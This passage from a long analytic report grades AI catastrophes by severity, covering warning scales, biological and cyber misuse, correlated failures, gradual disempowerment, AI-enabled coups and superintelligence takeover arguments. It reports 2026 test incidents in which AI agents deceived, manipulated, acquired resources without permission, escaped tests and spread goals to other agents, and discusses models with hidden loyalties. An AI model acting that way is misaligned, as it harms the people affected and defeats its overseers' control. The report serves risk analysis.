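| 4. Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5. Emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

These warning levels measure how much control people have lost, while the five levels of harm measure the effects on the world. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that warning levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people could, in theory, still reverse the situation.

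The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the AISI case at warning level 2, along with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but level 3 fits it best. The paper finds three of the seven behaviours in the case (deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission), and two in one system are enough for level 3. Three in one case is among the criteria for level 4, but those criteria also include widespread incidents and measurable harm, and it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them. AISI could still end the runs at will, which counts against level 4.

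One could even argue for warning level 1, because the behaviour arose in a controlled evaluation, though the people it targeted were real. A scale that allows four different grades for one incident isn't ready to trigger government action automatically. It is still useful for separating warning from damage, as in the AISI case, which deserves a fairly high warning level even though it caused almost no harm.

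### Biological misuse

A person who wants to cause a pandemic needs knowledge, materials, a way to make the pathogen and a way to release it, and must avoid getting caught. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) points out that the physical steps help explain why attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons are so rare, while cyberattacks are common. Of the four, biological weapons may depend most on knowledge, because many people could get the materials and equipment. AI advice could therefore remove the most important limit on biological attacks.

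Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. This is public evidence that people have tried to misuse AI in biology, but a disrupted attempt is little evidence of whether the person could have carried out the laboratory work.

Once an outbreak begins, the outcome depends on how quickly people respond compared with how quickly the pathogen spreads. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to 3^5 = 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection and 3^10 = 59,049 in the tenth. Detecting the outbreak five rounds later therefore means facing about 243 times as many new cases. The outbreak shrinks once each case leads to fewer than one more, so people have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Early detection, protective equipment,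 staying at home and vaccines all help, and most of them also work against natural diseases. These measures would no longer limit the harm if the outbreak were detected late or the health system were too overloaded to respond.

Barak is unsure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. Freely available models keep improving, so Barak expects developers will not always be able to keep dangerous advice out of reach. On this view, a model's refusal mainly delays misuse, and governments should use the delay to build other defences, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

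### Cyberattack on infrastructure

For cyberattacks, Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. Much software is insecure because companies earn money from new features and bear little of the cost of security flaws. If AI makes programming very cheap, they no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. AI could also help prove mathematically that important programs are free of whole classes of error. Small organisations that cannot afford security staff, such as many hospitals and city halls, could use AI agents to install updates and watch their networks around the clock.

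Barak makes an exception for the short run, because attackers may adopt new tools sooner. Evidence from 2026 fits both the general view and the exception. Google found a flaw that a criminal group had discovered with AI and planned to exploit on a mass scale, and The Next Web reports that Google's discovery prevented the attack. In another case, criminals used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in less than six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six* (2026), so a security team that reviewed its alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop them.

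The test incidents suggest that the advantage depends heavily on who is defending. Hugging Face caught its intruder, largely with its own AI-based defences. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. Barak's argument may well hold for large technology companies several years before it holds for rural hospitals, and attackers can target the hospitals in the meantime.

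Damage to infrastructure also stays limited because systems differ, operators can often run equipment by hand, and backups let them restore data. An attack reaches level 2 only if it gets past these protections in many places at once, for long enough that people die from lack of power, water or medical care. AI agents could make the differences between systems less of an obstacle by adapting an attack to each target, which once took a skilled person every time. Operators may lose the ability to run equipment by hand if they stop training staff to work without computers.

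Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, partly because the remedies take longer to deliver. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine takes months at best to develop, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. Attackers with a few weeks' lead would therefore probably do more lasting damage in biology than in computing, even if AI sped up attackers' and defenders' research equally.

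### AI-driven escalation of war

AI could also turn a crisis between states into a war that neither side wanted. Suppose two rivals each use AI to interpret satellite and radar data and recommend a response. One system classifies a military exercise as preparation for an attack and recommends raising the alert level. The other side's system detects the change and recommends the same. The two sides could keep escalating in this way even if both systems work as their designers intended.

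Human hesitation limits this danger. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had a few minutes to decide, and he had reason to doubt the warning because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. A government that fears a faster opponent could exploit those minutes has a motive to automate the judgement, and its rival then has the same motive.

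Financial markets have had this problem on a smaller scale. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by almost a tenth and then largely recovered within the hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. An exchange can impose such a pause on a market, but no one has that authority over two states at war. The nearest substitutes are direct contact between leaders and rules that require humans to make the decision to use force. Whether the harm stayed at level 2 would depend mostly on whether the war became nuclear and on what the survivors could rebuild.

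### Correlated failure of shared systems

The fourth route to level 2 is a fault in an AI system that many organisations use. Such a fault can stop them all at the same time, without an attacker or a war. This happened with ordinary software on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The harm stayed contained because the company withdrew the update within hours and technicians could restart the machines, often by hand.

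Averages hide this kind of risk. If 1,000 hospitals each lose their computers on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, about one hospital is down on a typical day. The chance that ten or more are down on the same day is about one in ten million. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier, they may instead all fail together on one day in 1,000. Each hospital's failure rate and the average number of failures are the same in both cases, but in the second case, about once every three years, there is nowhere to send the patients.

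A failure can also spread from one AI agent to another. In the OpenAI tests, agents that were supposed to work separately passed methods to one another and adopted goals from one another's messages. In the AISI tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents have the ingredients for a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. No such worm has spread on a large scale.

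Variety among suppliers, the ability to return to an earlier version, and staff who can work without the system all limit correlated failure. All three cost money and seem wasteful in a normal year, so competition tends to erode them. The defences that Barak recommends could add to the problem. Barak suggests that protecting many different systems may partly become a matter of protecting one common layer of AI. That would be cheaper and usually safer, but a flaw in the common layer would expose everyone who relied on it.

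### Do small incidents predict large ones?

After the 2026 incidents, a letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) warned that the same gaps in testing could allow a future model to compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. Inferring the risk of a large incident from small ones is common in safety work and has a mixed record.

Its best-known form comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931, Heinrich estimated that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. If the ratio were fixed, we could predict the number of serious accidents by counting the harmless ones. This method works fairly well when both kinds of accident have the same cause. For example, a worker who slips on an oily floor may get a bruise or a broken skull.

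Small accidents are a poor guide to large ones when their causes differ. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, although slips and falls have little to do with the pressure in a tank of fuel. Similarly, data on thousands of deleted databases can help estimate the risk of another deletion, but is of very little use for estimating the risk of a pandemic.

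Another method uses the sizes of past events. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, and the frequency falls in a regular way, so seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from records of small ones. The simplest version of this pattern is a power law:

number of events larger than x = N × (x / x₀)^(−a)

Here N is the yearly number of events larger than some modest size x₀, and a determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes 100 losses above $1 million each year. A loss above $100 billion is 100,000 times as large. If a is 1, losses that large happen 100 / 100,000 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. If a is 0.7, they happen about once in 32 years. These two values of a would be very hard to distinguish using a few years of incident reports, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of about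 30.

The calculation also assumes that the process stays the same. This is reasonable for earthquakes, because the Earth's crust changes slowly and building codes don't affect it, but AI developers replace their models every few months. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same kind of barrier as the models that escaped. A count of escapes would therefore have stayed at zero until a more capable model arrived. Newer models can also behave better. In Anthropic's recreation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

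Human attackers also break the pattern, because they choose when to attack. A group with a powerful new method may use it only once, against the most valuable target, without causing smaller incidents first. When defenders fix the weaknesses behind past incidents, attackers turn to those that remain, so a fall in the number of recorded incidents may mean better security or better-hidden attacks.

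The counts are unreliable. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think its three break-ins required public disclosure and confirmed them only after a newspaper report. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases. But the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases share a testing partner and a similar mistake, so counting them by company greatly overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

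Small incidents are more useful when investigators ask how close each one came to disaster. American nuclear regulators have done this since 1979. After an event at a power station, such as a pump failure, they estimate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed and let the reactor core melt. They can learn from a single event this way, and they don't need to assume a fixed ratio between small accidents and large ones.

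In the AISI case, the main protection left was one maintainer's judgement, and AISI warns that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects nine out of ten such attempts. If agents made 20 independent attempts on different projects, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

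## Permanent loss without extinction

A disaster is at level 3, not level 2, if people survive it but can never recover what they have lost. This could happen if power passed permanently to AI systems or to a few people who control AI, or if civilisation collapsed so completely that the survivors could never rebuild it.

Bostrom's 2013 paper describes the loss in terms of technological maturity, in which a civilisation has close to the highest economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. This includes collapse without recovery, a permanent halt in progress, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Rule by AI systems or a small group would usually be a "flawed realisation" instead, because the rulers would have advanced technology but waste most of what it makes possible.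 If they permanently banned research to protect their position, the result would be stagnation.

### Sudden and accumulating routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Either route could end at level 3 or level 4.

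| Step | Decisive route | Accumulative route |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Quickly through almost every essential system | Through particular groups of systems, such as finance or the news media |
| Reinforcement | Each gain in resources makes the next one easier, and nothing pushes back | Disruptions make one another worse and weaken society's ability to correct itself |
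| End | Irreversible takeover | A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed causes irreversible collapse |

The standard example of the decisive route is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers to become more capable, uses its new abilities to gain money and factories, and overcomes people's attempts to stop it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts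 grow into larger wars.

The scenario explains fairly well how a blackout could do far more damage in a weakened society than in a healthy one, but it is less convincing about why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections might make a collapse worldwide, but they do not explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild over the next thousand years. Without that explanation, the scenario belongs at level 2.

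A collapse would be permanent only if some lasting obstacle prevented recovery, and a few things could do so. Survivors would have to restart industry without the most accessible coal and oil, which earlier generations have already burned. If AI had done most skilled work for decades, few people would know how to do it, and the instructions might exist only on machines without power. But survivors would inherit libraries, refined metal and the knowledge that industry is possible. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies.

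### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to level 3 that doesn't require a triggering event, a collapse, or an AI system that seeks power. The argument has several premises, which are easier to judge separately.

They begin with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is deliberate control, since people can vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The other is that these institutions have always needed people in order to function:

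- Companies need workers, whose wages then pay for what companies sell. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century.
- Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.
- Cultures need living members. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how much harm it can do.

Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

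The next premise is that AI can replace people in all these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which calculation to do. AI that can do both leaves workers with fewer other tasks to move to. Competition then pushes companies and states to replace people, because requiring human approval for every decision puts them at a disadvantage against rivals that don't.

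Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little revenue if its citizens are badly educated or refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions can survive a large income from oil. But Norway still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people.

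The problem is worse under two further premises. The first is that institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. Christiano (2019) gave an early version of this concern in *What failure looks like*, arguing that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. The second is that losses spread from one institution to another. For example, companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying against limits to it.

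The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people remain wealthy, perhaps through shares or state payments, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, partly because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin's diagram of gradual loss of control shows only a version of the severe outcome, in which workers displaced by AI cannot afford to survive. The mild outcome is the better test of level 3 because people lose control without becoming poor or dying.

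### Can owners, voters and protesters stop it?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax that income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Because only a small fraction of people own much capital, Davidson expects great inequality, but he sees no reason why the owners would also lose power.

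Ownership may be less secure than this suggests. It depends on a state that enforces property rights, and somebody who lives entirely on investments has no wage to fall back on if the state stops doing so. Ownership can also become a formality. The British government collects taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend them. However, British monarchs lost that power through open conflict. Charles I lost a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost the throne to an invasion. The example shows that owners could keep formal power after losing real power, but not that this would happen without anyone noticing.

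Voters are another possible safeguard. Barak argues that a "permanent underclass" could not last in the United States while it remains a democracy, because AI is unpopular with voters of both parties and the government would have to respond to widespread economic pain. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem rather than solving it, because a population that lives on state payments no longer supports the state through its work, and the state gains economic power over the population.

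The danger this reply describes is real but not inevitable. In many democracies, pensioners live largely on state payments, yet politicians are afraid to offend them. Their power comes from their votes, so it would last only as long as elections decided who governed.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. That is true if the warning signs appear early. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so voters could see their wages rise for years before the collapse.

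Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating the public as onlookers. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Because the European Union has strong protections for workers and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI, Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, which makes a "global and permanent" loss less likely.

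Differences between countries are probably a better safeguard than protest. The Luddites lost, but later workers won shorter hours because factories could not run without them, and AI could remove that leverage. One large region that still governed itself might be enough to keep humanity's future open. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such regions would fall behind, because limits on AI slow economic growth, and that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least say.

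The deepest disagreement is about whether the most powerful people would lose control. Davidson doubts that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its developers intended. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers about the danger, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

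Davidson also sketches how the safeguards could fail. In this scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI that subtly flatters its users. People who hand over more decisions to AI gain an advantage over those who don't, and ideologies develop to justify handing them over. Careful investors keep some control, but their share of the economy shrinks. The AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Davidson suspects that this partial misalignment would not last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either solve the problem or prove too misaligned to help.

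### Rule by a few people

A small group might also take power on purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the dependence of rulers on other people. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, as their online summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes, and these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the research organisation that published the report, gives three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

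- The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A company's leader might, for example, hide one in a model that the army later adopts.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to outplan and outgun everyone else.

Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best systems, and several independent suppliers for the AI that governments rely on.

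Barak has a similar worry about ordinary government. If AI systems did the work of tax officials, they would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government told them to pursue its opponents. Barak thinks giving AI a good character would not be enough, because a system in a classified setting has too little information to recognise a power grab. Barak would instead give courts, legislatures, the press and the public strong AI systems of their own, so that they can keep up with the executive.

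A coup counts as level 3 only if nobody can ever undo it. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, generals changed sides, the economy failed or a foreign army invaded. AI could prevent some of these endings, since loyal AI forces would not change sides and could keep following a dead ruler's instructions. Foreign rivals would remain a threat until one regime dominated the world. A coup in a single country could therefore be terrible for its people without permanently limiting humanity's future.

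Rule by a few people could also turn into rule by AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the LessWrong forum points out that plotters who rely on AI to seize power cannot easily use other people to keep the AI in check. If the AI is misaligned, it could take power for itself.

If the arrival of AGI goes badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors rather than a single plot or failure. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI. A terrorist attack then leads the US government to reserve new models for national security and AI research, and China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

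This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, but Barak's claim is weaker because the outcome only has to be very bad, not permanent. The example would be at level 2 if it ended in a war that civilisation survived, and at level 3 if it left a few officials in sole control of advanced AI for ever. The guess is reasonable but hard to test, because investigators can find several causes behind almost any disaster.

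### Hard cases

A world where everyone is rich, healthy and safe would still be at level 3 if AI systems made all the important decisions and nobody could ever change that. Most people today have little influence over where civilisation goes, but people acting together have often changed how their societies work, and in this world they no longer could. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within the states around them.

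A benevolent AI ruler is harder to classify. Davidson argues that humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Barak argues that a future controlled by AI or an unelected few is not a good one, even if people are well off. If people can take back the decisions they hand over, they have only delegated them, which Sienicki and Sienicki do not count as disempowerment. If people cannot take them back, the case meets the definition of level 3.

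Irrevocable rule by a benevolent AI may still not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because the AI might achieve nearly everything humanity could have hoped for. That depends on whether self-government is a large part of humanity's potential, which is a question of values. For assessing risk, it seems safer to put any irrevocable AI rule at level 3, however good the ruler appears, because if people had misjudged it, they could not remove it.

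A worldwide tyranny that lasts 200 years and then falls is at level 2, provided that people can recover from it. The ladder classifies disasters by what remains possible afterwards, and 200 years is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed. Level 2 includes harms of very different sizes, and this would be one of the worst, since about eight generations would live under it.

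The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the term "i-risk", from the Japanese word *ikigai* (a reason for living), for a future in which AI does everything better than people and leaves them without a purpose. If people remain in control, they can reserve some work for themselves, and many will find a purpose anyway. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play. If people cannot change course, the loss of control, not the loss of purpose, puts the case at level 3.

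### Why nobody can see permanence begin

In its fiftieth year, a tyranny that will last for 200 years may look exactly like one that will never end.

A regime's survival for 100 years is only weak evidence about whether it is bound to fall eventually. Suppose that one regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and it is certain to fall eventually. Now suppose that another regime's yearly chance of falling starts at 1 per cent but halves every century as the regime tightens its grip. It has about a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first century and about a 23 per cent chance of never falling.

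If a regime's yearly chance of falling stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the regime will eventually fall. It can be permanent only if that chance keeps shrinking towards zero, and whether it does depends on events far in the future.

A forecast that a loss will be permanent can still be based on evidence of how much control people have left. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether democratic methods still change what governments do. Some of these signs are ambiguous. For example, a company's owners may let AI make most decisions because they like the results, and may be able to stop at any time. Kulveit and colleagues do not settle how to distinguish useful assistance from a loss of influence, or at what point the loss becomes critical.

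A more direct test is to try taking control back. A ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week and see whether its staff can still run it, or overrule the systems' advice on something important and see whether its own decision takes effect. Failure would be a serious warning, and it might come early enough for people to rebuild the skills and powers they had lost. Even if the ministry passed, that would not show that people will still have control in 50 years.

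## Extinction and outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction, level 4 on the ladder, is much harder to bring about than the death of most people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Survivors would be scattered across the world, and some would depend little on electricity, trade or government. Evidence that AI could wreck civilisation is therefore not enough to show that it could cause extinction.

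Extinction could follow even a disaster that left survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

### From a hazard to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route from an AI hazard to an existential catastrophe into steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

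1. **Hazard.** Something has to start the process, such as a misaligned system, a malicious user or a careless company.
2. **Effects in the world.** The AI needs tools and permissions, or people who act on what it tells them.
3. **Spread.** Harm has to pass from one system to others that depend on it. For example, a power cut can stop communications, which emergency services need. Backups can stop the spread unless they fail for the same reason.
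4. **Failed intervention.** People notice too late, cannot agree what to do, or lack the means to do it. An off switch may not help if copies are running elsewhere, or if hospitals cannot work without the system.
5. **Catastrophe.** The damage reaches the scale of a civilisation. It may feed on itself, as when failed communications delay the repairs that would restore them.
6. **Failed survival or recovery.** For extinction, something has to kill every remaining group or destroy the conditions they need to live.

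Some steps may overlap, and some routes skip several of them. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, needs no catastrophe at all. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total probability in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss if C happens. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10 per cent chance and Q is 90 per cent, so the first term is 1 per cent. If gradual disempowerment adds 2 per cent, the total is 3 per cent.

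Q can be misleading on its own. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of C from 10 to 2 per cent, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered anyway. The first term might fall only from 1 to 0.8 per cent, and Q would then drop from 90 to 60 per cent. The world would be safer, even though any catastrophe that did happen would be more likely to be permanent.

Most of the evidence concerns the early steps toward extinction. In the test incidents of 2026, AI agents caused real effects outside their tests, and research on infrastructure shows how failures can spread. Neither explains why the last survivors would die, and the best-known attempt to explain it assumes an AI far more capable than people.

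### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, an essay their MIRI colleagues wrote independently of the book, presents a similar case. It has five main premises.

The first is that AI will improve beyond human ability. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games and within three days was far better than any human player. Developers can also add computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and AI can speed up AI research.

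*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this feedback may already have begun, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering. It also cites David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as one of the strongest cases against a runaway process. One of Thorstad's arguments is that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is mainly an objection to the speed of progress. AI could still pass human ability slowly, which would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

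MIRI's next premise is that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it adapts to every obstacle and keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that any system able to complete long, complicated tasks must behave similarly. People who tried to switch off such a system or change its goal would then be obstacles too.

Sienicki and Sienicki reply that a capable AI need not seek power, because that depends on the system and its constraints. They also point out that autonomy depends partly on how a company deploys the AI, since the company can let it recommend actions without letting it carry them out. MIRI expects companies to give AI wide access anyway, because they want it to have large effects on the world. This prediction seems right.

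The third premise is that the AI's goals would be wrong. Developers train AI systems by adjusting them until they behave well, but good behavior does not show what goals the systems have learned. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar that they now often satisfy with junk food. Testing may not reveal the problem, because an AI that planned to take over would behave well until it had a real opportunity.

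The comparison with evolution is imperfect. MIRI acknowledges that modern training is much less random than natural selection, and developers can inspect the results and try again. When Anthropic recreated its worst test incident, newer models took severely harmful action less often. But MIRI would not find this reassuring, because those models had no real chance to take over. A superintelligence is difficult to test safely, which is a good reason for caution but also means that few results available today could count against the premise.

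MIRI then argues that an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to kill people, because they use land, water and energy that it could use for something else, and because they might build a rival AI. Even if people posed no threat, waste and heat from the AI's rapidly expanding industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

Some critics answer with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses after cars were invented. The reply is convincing, because the law does not guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. A better objection is that a superintelligence might have to give up almost none of its resources to spare people.

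The last premise is that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. In a week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects them to avoid much of the delay, for example by using simulations and very small machines. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical. He argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fast thinking would clearly be a great advantage, but nobody knows how quickly a superintelligence could turn it into physical power.

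MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. A 90 per cent chance that all five premises are true requires each to be about 98 per cent likely, given the ones before it (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). That seems too confident, especially for the claim that the AI would have reason to kill everyone. But even if each premise were only 70 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 per cent, which is still alarming.

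### Takeover without extinction

An AI could take control of the world without killing everyone. If people could never regain control, this would be a level 3 outcome. Public debate often blurs this difference. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) makes rough starting estimates from groups of comparable events. It estimates that the expected degree of AI control over the world is far higher than the odds of extinction.

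In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. Deaths here include people changed so drastically without their consent that they are effectively no longer the same person. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but the reasoning is clear enough to check.

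| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys the conditions people need | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AI has a goal that involves killing or transforming people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row gives Greenblatt's estimate for cases in which industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average. This adds about 26 percentage points to the expected share of deaths, bringing it to roughly half.

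The figure for industrial expansion depends on how little the AI would give up by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. A reply to the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar range, from one part in a billion to one in a trillion. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss.

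Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight concern at 85 per cent. The concern might come from the AI's own preferences, or from other powerful beings, such as aliens, that would reward it for sparing people. Greenblatt also estimates about a 20 per cent chance that slight concern would not be enough, for example because rival AI systems were racing one another. This gives a 68 per cent chance that slight concern exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8). Greenblatt then lowers the remaining risk somewhat, because some AI systems might care a lot or have no wish to expand quickly. Slight concern would protect people much less during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win.

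One reader accepts the reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argues that developers who could make an AI care about actual people would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. On those figures, industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone. Greenblatt's estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive seems more reliable than the 85 per cent, because physics and economics give a rough figure for the first, whereas nobody has evidence about the leftover preferences of a superintelligence.

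Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about the spread of outcomes. He expects people to fight back rather than die passively as factories expand around them, so the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. This affects how people should prepare. Shelters and stores of food could save many lives in a takeover that would otherwise kill half of humanity, but they would make little difference if the AI either had no need to kill people or hunted down every survivor.

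### RAND's study of the means

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. It tries to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considers the threats of nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

- They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and dispersed, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland unusable.
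- They could not rule out extinction by engineered diseases. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would need another way to reach them.
- They concluded that deliberate heating of the planet could make it uninhabitable, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

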